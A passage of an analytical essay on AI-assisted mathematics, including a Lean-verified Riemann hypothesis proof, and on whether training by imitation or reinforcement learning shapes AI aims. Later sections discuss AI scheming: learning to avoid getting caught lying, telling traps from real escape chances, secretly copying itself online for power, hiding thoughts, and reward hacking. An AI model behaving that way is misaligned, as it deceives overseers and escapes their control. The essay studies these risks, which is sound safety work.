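3. The third stage uses the symmetry of the zeta function. A zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The guide describes the second and third stages as well understood. The difficulty is in the first stage, which uses chains of theta lifts.

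### How others checked the proof

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from basic axioms, so it will reject every flawed argument an AI model produces on the way to a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

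But a kernel can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top, so someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, describes how volunteers checked both the statement and the proof. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's public library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

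Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* on a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, and the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the shorter one had passed in six kernels. It is less than half a percent of the original length, so most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary, as Alpöge had already said. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge was joking in his widely reported remark about a written version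 of more than 250,000 pages.

### Whether the proof contains new ideas

A correct proof could still consist entirely of known ideas in a new order. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians found a lot of familiar material in the proof. Under this weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but they need not all be on the critical line. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

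Keating's first impression was that the November proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of it was a deep conceptual advance and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, called the situation ridiculous because mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is.

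Since then, several mathematicians have been rewriting the argument for people to read. Rubinstein's guide, which three AI models helped to write, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. So by early December the readable accounts explained fairly well why a certain bound on the primes would be enough to prove the hypothesis, but they did not yet fully explain why the bound holds, which is the part most likely to contain any new concept.

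What mathematicians know about that part gives some support to both sides. People invented theta lifts and its other main tools before language models existed. But chaining about √X lifts to replace the repeated zeros in Stepanov's argument appears to be new. At the least, this is an unexpected connection of the kind Tao had in mind. It would count as a new concept in Benson-Tilsen's stronger sense if mathematicians had to change how they think about primes to understand it, or began using it on other problems. Alpöge expects someone to find a far simpler route, which could keep little of the chain.

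De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), argue that something nobody can understand shouldn't count as a proof, because a proof has to give people insight. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it is less helpful for judging what AI can do, since an argument can depend on a new idea before anyone can explain it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the result to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move baffled expert Go players at first, but they came to understand and admire it after studying the game.

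If every ingredient of the proof turns out to be familiar, then the Riemann hypothesis needed less new mathematics than experts thought. That would not show that Claude is unable to invent concepts, because the problem would not have required any new ones.

### How much discovery has sped up

A few spectacular results can misrepresent the overall rate of discovery. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published on 14 August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected every public record of discoveries they could find and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that some mistakes probably remain.

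The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can exploit. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, people reported 9 in 2025 and 36 in 2026 up to 24 June. The number for the encryption software OpenSSL rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of these. More serious flaws also increased. In cURL, the number rated above the lowest severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in 2026, although only 3 of those 14 carried a sign that AI had found them. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly.

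These findings matter for security but are weaker evidence about novel reasoning. A newly discovered flaw in a program is often an example of a known type of mistake, so a model that has learned the types can find many new examples without a new concept.

Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but found it hard to measure. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the main public archive in July, up from 377 in January, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. Three problems from several famous lists of open problems had solutions in 2026 that involved AI. One was the Jacobian conjecture, and another was half of a problem about infinite groups, which OpenAI's Astra solved by constructing a group that many had doubted could exist.

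The study followed seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in algorithmic optimisation, the work of making programs or methods more efficient. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but these made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The developers of the chess program Stockfish had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. These results puzzled the researchers because another team had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems tested.

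They suggest several explanations. People may have spent far more money using AI to look for vulnerabilities, or some problems may suit language models better than others. Companies may also keep their improvements to algorithms secret.

The study predates the autumn results, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, its 706 results and the Riemann proof, so its judgement on mathematics is now too cautious. Those results are proofs rather than faster algorithms, so they don't show whether the study's finding about optimisation still holds.

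### Warning sign or specialised skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for many years, sees the Riemann proof as an alarm. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, he said people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had enriched a million tons of uranium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already linked the Riemann hypothesis to dangerous AI in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he imagined an AI that takes apart the solar system to build enough computers to settle the question.

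Yudkowsky is right that naming a test in advance makes the result harder to explain away. The proof also came much sooner than most people expected. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of a group of famous problems that includes the hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. This is a reason to be less confident in views about AI that rest on such forecasts.

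But the test is only a good one if a system needs dangerous general abilities to pass it. Chess was once seen as a similar test, but the programs that mastered it couldn't do anything else. Understanding AI suggests the same could be true of the Riemann hypothesis. The skill needed to prove it might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and we might end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. In mathematics, programs such as Lean can give a model feedback on which proofs are valid, but medicine and materials science have no equivalent.

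The comparison with chess is imperfect, because Claude is a general-purpose model and nobody built it just for number theory. METR found no acceleration in optimisation records, even though they are among the easiest results to check, since anyone can run the program and time it. So the view that AI makes discoveries wherever a program can check the results can't be right, unless the companies have made the missing discoveries and not published them.

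A checker such as Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't show whether a half-finished approach will lead anywhere. Someone working on a proof this long has to make many such judgements, which takes the discernment that Byrnes describes. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain looks like an example of that discernment. This is some evidence that the model's judgement goes beyond what a checker could supply, at least in mathematics. But Alpöge made the largest judgements, choosing the problem and the approach, and there is little comparable evidence from fields such as law or business strategy.

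### Which claims the evidence refutes

The results refute Wyeth's 2025 claim. Language models have now contributed to theorems that mathematicians care about a great deal, including some that experts had failed to prove for generations. The results also undermine the idea that models can't sustain a long argument, at least when the models can write down their work and check it. Wyeth's doubt that training would produce this ability outside a narrow class of tasks has held up better, because most of the impressive results so far come from mathematics and code.

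The evidence on whether AI can learn from little experience is mixed. The best system on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles needs fewer actions than people do, so AI can now work out some unfamiliar rules more efficiently than people. But the system has had far more training than any person. Nobody has shown that a model with a human amount of training could do the same, and the puzzles are much simpler than developing a new science.

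It is still unclear whether AI can meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, a steady supply of concepts as good as a human scientist's. OpenAI's 706 results suggest that AI can supply proofs in bulk, but they don't show that it can do the same with concepts. They do answer the old complaint that FunSearch couldn't be left running to produce more. The Riemann proof may contain a new concept, and mathematicians should be able to tell as they work through its arithmetic over the coming months. AI has not yet passed RAND's test, which is to produce an idea that people can grasp and build on, but a good explanation of the proof could change that.

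The evidence bears least on Byrnes's claim that language models can't keep building discoveries on earlier discoveries without people. The claim was not refuted in 2026, mostly because nobody tested it. The Riemann project did involve some accumulation. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, and later steps over the next six weeks depended on earlier ones. One clue came from an argument in OpenAI's published results that Alpöge recognised as a version of Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. But a human made that connection, chose the goal and steered the work, and a proof checker tested which arguments were valid. Six weeks is also far too short to show whether such progress would continue or stall once the new ideas had accumulated.

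## Why skills learned from human text may be easier to align

Claude suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, which random output would almost never do, so the ability must have come from somewhere. Byrnes thinks people should ask where any capable AI gets its capabilities, because whatever produces them probably shapes its aims too. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he answers that today's language models mostly write what a person would write in similar circumstances. If he is right, current models behave well because they imitate people, and this reason applies only while imitation supplies most of their competence.

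### How pretraining turns observations into behaviour

When a training text continues with the letter "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. This turns an observation directly into behaviour, without requiring the model to have a goal. A base model, which has had only pretraining, learns only in this way.

Human brains work differently. Someone listening to a friend predicts the sounds that will come next, but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat, and no simple rule converts the predicted sounds into those commands. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes argues that they do it because they want to, consciously or not. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model has no such preference and learns to continue the writing of both.

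This matters for alignment because a model that learns human skills also learns human habits and norms. For example, a model that learns to continue a doctor's letters learns some medicine and how doctors usually treat their patients. Byrnes thinks such models also acquire human-like desires, since these underlie much of the behaviour they reproduce.

He illustrates this with a rough picture of what a base model might do. Some of its behaviour is kind and would stay kind if circumstances changed, some is kind only until an opportunity for betrayal comes along, and the rest is incoherent or bad-tempered. Sincere kindness is much more common than the treacherous sort, because kindness in human writing is seldom the first step in a ruthless plot. Preference training then removes most of the incoherent and bad-tempered behaviour. It can't separate sincere kindness from treacherous kindness, because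 the two look the same to whoever is judging, but there is also no reason for it to favour treachery, so sincere kindness remains much more common.

Nobody has measured that ratio, so the picture explains Byrnes's view but doesn't prove it. He also admits exceptions. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, made death threats, and users can still trick models into behaviour few people would show. Training data contains fiction and raw data as well as records of how people act, and a model may generalise from this mix in ways a person wouldn't.

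### The contribution of each stage in bits

In Byrnes's invented example of a hard proof, the chance of success rises in stages from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 30%. The rise is easier to analyse in bits. One bit is a doubling of the chance, so each stage contributes log₂(chance after ÷ chance before) bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
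| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Preference training | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of about 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes says 99%, which doesn't quite match his numbers, but a small change to his example would give that figure. An untrained model picks almost evenly from its whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token string is 10⁻⁵⁰, and any hard proof is much longer. For a particular 500-token string, the starting chance would be 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ and pretraining's share would be about 99.9%. A proof can be worded in many ways, which raises the starting chance somewhat, but pretraining's share would still be very high.

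So the share depends heavily on the answer's length, and many of the bits specify spelling, grammar and notation, which makes it a poor measure of what shapes a model's aims. The two later stages supply only 8.2 bits between them, but that is enough to turn something a base model does once in 300 attempts into the normal behaviour. Human text includes many liars and schemers, and a base model can write all of them. In principle, a stage that contributes 5% of the bits could decide which of these characters the finished model resembles.

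Byrnes's second reason for thinking that imitation dominates is that later training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Preference training uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses more computing power than preference training, but most of it goes to generating attempts rather than updating the weights. He therefore describes the later stages as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, and doubts that they build new ones from scratch. Researchers can test this by checking whether a base model can already do what the finished model does.

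### Experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly selects

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 that play down the role of reinforcement learning. The best known, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a measure called pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

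The measure separates how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test would score 1% with one attempt per problem, but 92% with 256 attempts. Another model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others would score 50% however often it tries. The second model is far more useful, even though the first can solve more of the problems.

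Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, mainly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate training run, the score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

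The base models might have been only guessing, since a wrong argument can end in a correct number. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the base model solved only rarely, and it had given at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The researchers found the same general pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Byrnes says he isn't sure how far to trust the paper's numbers, but they support his description of later training as selection.

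A second approach is to improve a base model's answers without training it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a program that drafts an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. The program then tends to keep whichever version has the higher probability under the base model, without any information about which is correct. It is designed to sample answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

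This method raised the score of a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion weights from 49.6% to 74.8% on a set of competition problems. Training the same model with reinforcement learning instead raised it to 78.5%. On a programming test, the sampling method scored higher than reinforcement learning, 57.3% against 53.7%. These results show that the base model's probabilities contained most of the information it needed to improve. But sampling generates about nine times as much text per answer, and it was compared with fairly modest training on mathematics problems, so it may not be able to replace the much larger training runs at leading labs.

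Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it produce that kind of step. They then had the base model write the answers, using the reasoning model's internal activity only to decide which change to apply and when.

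For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered an average of about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although the researchers altered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Random changes of the same size made the answers worse. The base models could apparently already perform most of the steps but did not use them at the right times. The method worked less well on harder problems. With the largest pair, which had 32 billion weights, it recovered 94% of the gap on school mathematics but only 49% to 60% on two sets of competition problems. The researchers had also fitted the changes to the reasoning model's own writing, so the changes may have carried some of that model's knowledge into the base model.

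Some of what looks like better reasoning is just better presentation. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that short training mainly taught a 1.5-billion-weight model to lay out its steps and mark its final answer so that the grading program could find it. They also took 29 problems that a related model got right only after training and gave the base version 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29. Another 2,000 training steps did raise accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when formatting didn't count.

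Distillation, which trains one model on solutions that another has written, gave different results. Yue and colleagues found that it extended the range of problems a model could solve, and Venhoff and colleagues could recover only 11% of the gap for distilled models. This complicates the argument about alignment, because a distilled model imitates an AI rather than people. Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model, for example, learned partly this way. If the teacher got its habits from rewards, the student will copy those habits along with the skills. The argument for easier alignment therefore requires models to imitate people, so a high share of imitation in general isn't enough.

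### Experiments in which it adds new skills

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model does in its attempts, so a rare useful step may disappear before training reinforces it. Suppose such a step appears in 1% of attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, it has an 85% chance of never producing the step. With 512 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed might therefore come from how developers run the training, and more attempts or longer training might avoid it.

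Researchers at NVIDIA tried both in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions. The model's average score with one attempt rose by 14.7% in mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles. Scores with one attempt can't show whether the model learned new skills or used old ones more reliably. But other researchers credit this line of work, known as ProRL, with extending what a model could do on some puzzles it had been bad at.

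ProRL stopped helping after about 3,000 training steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stalled at that point and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores began to improve again, whereas more training with 16 attempts made them worse. The researchers concluded that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning are limits of particular training set-ups. This is a good reason not to treat the negative results from 2025 as permanent.

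*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a new skill. It uses puzzles based on an old video game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the puzzles and a notation for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family within 128 attempts.

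Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned zero reward, so there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a solution passed. After this warm-up, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but it occasionally succeeded, so they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%, including on puzzles the model had not trained on.

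If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles without success, its original success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Reinforcement learning would then have supplied at least 12 bits, compared with 8.2 for both later stages together in Byrnes's example. So reinforcement learning can do more than refine existing skills, although here it needed researchers to design a reward for partial progress. In related tests, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of skills, but they did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

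### Evidence from 2026

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) checked how common such cases are among models that developers have released. Yang compared 20 of these models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the models they had started from, and divided each improvement into three parts. "Finishing" means giving an answer before the allowed length runs out. "Reliability" means being right more often once finished. "Reach" means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus any losses in the other direction.

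When the length limit was tight, finishing accounted for about 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five of these successes held up after more attempts or a close reading. Two of the five came from the latest ProRL model, which had been trained for an unusually long time.

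All 20 started from models that could already reason at length, so the study measures what reinforcement learning adds after distillation or similar training. Yang leaves open whether reach grows with scale. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion weights had more reach than any smaller model, but part of the difference came from how the grading program handled answer formatting.

Some evidence suggests that larger base models also have abilities they seldom show. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models with up to 120 billion weights can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though they may succeed infrequently. This fits the selection view, but the report has no matching models trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much that training would add. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026)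 describes the question as unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens what a base model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's competence. This seems the best reading of the experiments, though most of them used models far smaller than those at the leading labs.

Selection alone could be enough for important discoveries. If a base model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99% of the time, its chance of getting every step right is about 1 in 23,000. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, that chance becomes 37%. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, but it can complete proofs that the base model would almost never finish. The results from small models are therefore compatible with the mathematics of 2026, and they don't imply a limit on what language models can discover.

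A model can therefore go well beyond its base model in practice while each step still looks like something a person might write. The steps come from human text, but the reward increasingly determines how the model combines them. A sequence of ordinary steps can serve a purpose few people would choose, so human-like reasoning is only limited evidence of human-like aims.

### Whether a predictor resembles what it predicts

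Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Pretraining rewards a model for predicting people, and something can be very good at predicting people without being like them. For example, a crossword setter can fill in the grid first and write the clues afterwards. If the clues come before the answers on the published page, a model has to solve them to predict the answers. Prediction can therefore require abilities that the writer never used, and the process behind those abilities might be quite unlike a human mind.

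If so, the human-sounding text could be a performance. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky often speaks of an actress behind a mask. An actress who plays a kind character has to understand kindness but doesn't have to be kind, and the audience can't tell from the play what she will do after it ends.

Byrnes thinks this objection relies on how prediction works in people. A person forms an expectation and then separately decides what to do, depending on what they want. The actress knows her character's next line and chooses to say it because she wants to keep her job. A base model makes no such decision, because its prediction becomes its output. Pretraining doesn't require a second set of desires that makes the model play along for now.

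This is a good answer to the idea that a base model must have a hidden agent inside it, but a less convincing reason to expect human-like behaviour everywhere. Pretraining checks a model's predictions only on the training texts, and two systems that agree on all of those could still behave differently in a new situation. Byrnes accepts part of this, saying it would also be wrong to think that a trained model behaves just like a person. The reassurance is strongest where people have left many examples of what they do, and weaker where a model has abilities that no person has, because there is no human behaviour for it to match.

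### How long the advantage lasts

If Byrnes's argument is right, alignment is easier for as long as imitation of people supplies most of an AI's competence. A base model already contains a lot of decent behaviour, so developers mainly have to bring it out. But the argument doesn't make every language model safe. Byrnes says his rule of thumb could stop being true if reinforcement learning grows enough, and that people should then worry more about deception. One commenter told him that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing part of training, so papers from 2025 may not stay relevant for long. This is a serious concern because Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that changes to the training could get past what had looked like a limit.

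Byrnes believes that the advantage will disappear before superintelligence. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If developers do take language models far beyond human knowledge, something other than imitation must be supplying the new competence. He expects the first outcome but thinks it hardly matters which one occurs, because he believes that whatever replaces imitation would be ruthless by default in both cases.

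The commenter thought optimists would reply that a model that starts from human imitation might keep human-like goals even as it learns to pursue outcomes and make discoveries of its own. Byrnes answers that as the models in his sealed box replaced old knowledge with new over centuries, the influence of pretraining would fade until everything depended on how they selected what to keep. That seems plausible for their knowledge but is less clear for their values, because models that began with human norms might use those norms to decide what to keep, and so pass them on. This would depend on what drives the selection.

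## Why open-ended discovery may produce ruthless AI

Imitating people may keep a language model's behavior decent but also limit what it can discover. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that the same limit constrains both what such models can do and how dangerous they can be, so removing it to make them more capable would also allow them to be more dangerous.

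Ruthenis started with the example of people, the only known systems that picture a future they want, search for actions that would bring it about, and hide their intentions when that helps. People with slightly different values have also fought each other viciously. The traditional worry about advanced AI is about a system that could do all this better than people. Ruthenis agreed with the optimists that language models don't secretly plot, and thought developers could make them a thousand times larger without risking the end of the world. But Ruthenis took this as a sign that language models were not on the way to general intelligence, reasoning that a system that can't plan like this wouldn't invent whole new fields of science either.

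The essay describes how developers could miss the danger. A developer correctly concludes that current models are safe, then finds a design flaw that limits them and fixes it with a small change. The change also removes the property that made the models safe. The developer still sees the result as a slightly improved language model, so doesn't reassess its safety. Ruthenis expects something like this because the big labs are deliberately looking for ways past such limits.

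One reader replied that a model might have one of the two limits without the other. It might be able to plan only by writing its reasoning down, in which case people could read its plans. The reader thought there was about a 15% chance of AI that can automate research but can't plan silently, and a second reader thought it was much more likely. A third agreed that this would help a great deal, but said nobody was on course to ensure that what models write reflects how they reason.

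Ruthenis also predicted that language models would do nothing really interesting under the training methods then in use. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the resulting models have helped prove famous theorems. So either the prediction was wrong, or the new training is one of the changes Ruthenis warned about. To tell which, we need an explanation of why greater ability would bring greater danger, such as the one Byrnes offers.

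### Two sources of competence

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that if an AI founded a company and ran it successfully for years, only imitation of people or consequentialism could explain its success in practice. Consequentialism here means that the AI has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning programs both work this way.

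Byrnes thinks such a search is ruthless by default, because it selects whatever scores highest on the objective and ignores anything the objective leaves out. He does not object to ruthless programs playing chess or designing computer chips, where they can do little harm. But if a program can act in the wider world and its objective is a person's happiness, forcibly drugging that person may score very well.

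Readers asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two explanations. One suggested letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best work and training it on that. Byrnes replied that the model's mistakes would build up with each round. He conceded that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He said that if there were another promising route, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it.

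This last argument fits badly with Byrnes's belief that nobody has yet discovered the most important algorithm. If he is right about that, he can't infer much from the methods people are working on now. His better argument is that the human brain makes its discoveries through reinforcement learning and planning. That makes consequentialism a likely route to open-ended discovery, though it may not be the only one.

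### How a rule for keeping ideas becomes an objective

Byrnes argues that an AI making discoveries without people must select its ideas by some test of success, such as whether an experiment worked or a company made money. The test then acts as an objective, and each round of learning makes the AI a little more like a system designed to pass it.

The influence of pretraining could fade quickly. If each round of learning replaced 1% of whatever influence human text still had (an invented figure), about half would remain after 69 rounds and only 0.004% after 1,000. But this assumes that nothing renews the influence. One of Byrnes's readers proposed continuing to train the AI's character for as long as it learns. If a tenth of the material in every round came from such training, the influence would level off near 10%. That might not be enough, since the other 90% might prevail whenever the two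 conflicted.

The same reader doubted that a test of success would have to determine the whole system's aims. People interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold. They also set themselves subgoals, and often notice when achieving one has taken them away from what they really wanted. An AI could similarly check what it learns against its existing character. People also learn a lot just from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome. The reader thought measures like these were more than 50% likely to produce nice AI, but was less confident about superintelligence.

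Byrnes complains that people who work on language models often assume someone will solve continual learning without asking what the AI will learn from. His complaint is fair, and the reader's proposal at least partly answers it. Nobody has tested the proposal over anything like the centuries of learning Byrnes has in mind, but his claim that the test of success would eventually determine everything is also a prediction about a system nobody has built.

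### Whether an AI could imitate human invention

People discover things and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes says this is because evolution gave them social instincts as well as the ability to pursue goals. Another reader asked whether an AI could learn by imitation both the way people invent things and the instincts that restrain them.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes answers with the example of the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error. An imitator watches this program improve over a million rounds of practice, and then the imitator's weights are frozen. It may be able to copy a beginner's moves or an expert's, but to copy the improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to another network's weights while its own stayed fixed. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power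 could do this. He thinks a real one can't, because the only practical way to find out what a million steps of learning produce is to run them, which is no longer imitation.

Some readers thought he underestimated what a frozen model can do. A model can write notes to itself, and reinforcement learning can reward it for notes that prove useful. One reader trained a small network to copy a standard strategy for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Its training examples were 50 steps long, but it kept learning sensibly up to step 100. This shows that a frozen network can copy a simple learning rule and use it for somewhat longer than it was trained to, but that is still very far from founding a new science.

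Imitation might still teach an AI to judge what is worth learning, even if Byrnes is right that it can't supply the learning itself. Byrnes thinks human skills such as mathematics depend on reinforcement learning in the brain, which makes a mathematician less likely to try a failed strategy again on similar problems. On his account, then, a mind can learn from rewards, make open-ended discoveries and still care about people, so the difficulty lies in what gets rewarded.

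### From being helpful to appearing helpful

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he says almost every reward in the technical literature is of this kind. Such a reward can't distinguish an honest AI from one that lies without getting caught. If overseers catch and punish nine lies out of ten, lying is a bad strategy on average, but a capable AI can learn to recognise when it won't be caught. Byrnes therefore expects "don't lie" to become "don't get caught lying", and "be helpful" to become "appear helpful".

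Byrnes thinks such an AI would, if it were sure of getting away with it, secretly put a copy of itself on the internet to gather money and power. Money and power would help with almost any goal. If the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, for example, the copy could pay for more experiments or hire ghostwriters. Byrnes admits that training doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy, so most of the essay deals with reasons it might not find this one.

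Developers could set traps that look like chances to misbehave, and punish an AI that falls for them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught the prisoner which attempts fail without creating any desire to stay. Similarly, an AI would learn to tell traps from real opportunities.

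The comparison assumes that the prisoner wanted freedom from the start. That assumption fits an AI whose desires all come from its rewards, if it has already learned from them that breaking rules can bring more reward. It fits a language model less well, because a model that learned mostly from ordinary human writing may begin with little wish to escape. Traps might then catch the first signs of such a wish before training strengthened it.

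Another suggestion is that training should favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell". Byrnes replies that learning programs can handle exceptions whenever doing so earns more reward. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. He takes more seriously the idea of using AI overseers that improve along with the AI in training, and grants that they might stop it from becoming very deceptive. But they would still miss some misconduct and would need to be trustworthy themselves.

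A reader of his 2026 essay argued that evolution had already solved a similar problem. Our ancestors did better if they seemed like good allies, and most people ended up actually caring about their friends, because pretending would take constant effort and people are good at seeing through each other. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than people can watch each other, since they can record all its behaviour, examine its internal workings and run the same situation many times.

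Byrnes thinks keeping up a pretence is easy. People can discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors without confusing the two, and he believes lying tires people mainly because they feel bad about it. He also argues that evolution selected the brain's reward system from among alternatives, whereas AI developers normally write one reward and train on it. If developers found scheming inside an AI, repeating the training would produce it again, and punishing the scheming might teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

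In humans, pressure to seem trustworthy can lead to real concern for others, but knowing this doesn't give developers a way to get the same result in software. Byrnes agrees that a solution probably exists, and thinks it will need rewards that respond to an AI's thoughts as well as its behaviour. He believes human social instincts work this way. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he guesses that genes specify the relevant part of the brain's reward system in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines contain.

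### Literal reward functions

Reinforcement learning has a long record of programs that earned reward in ways nobody wanted. One of them, PlayFun, paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In the 2010s, people who worried about AI often discussed such cases, along with stories in which a machine causes a disaster by following an instruction literally. Many people now find these worries quaint, because a language model asked to help make paperclips will just help in a normal way.

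Byrnes agrees about language models, but attributes their common sense to imitation. He argues that an AI that doesn't imitate people learns only facts from watching them. In his example, an observer without social instincts sees a man join a queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want some. Such an AI would get its wants from its reward function, which rewards what its code literally specifies.

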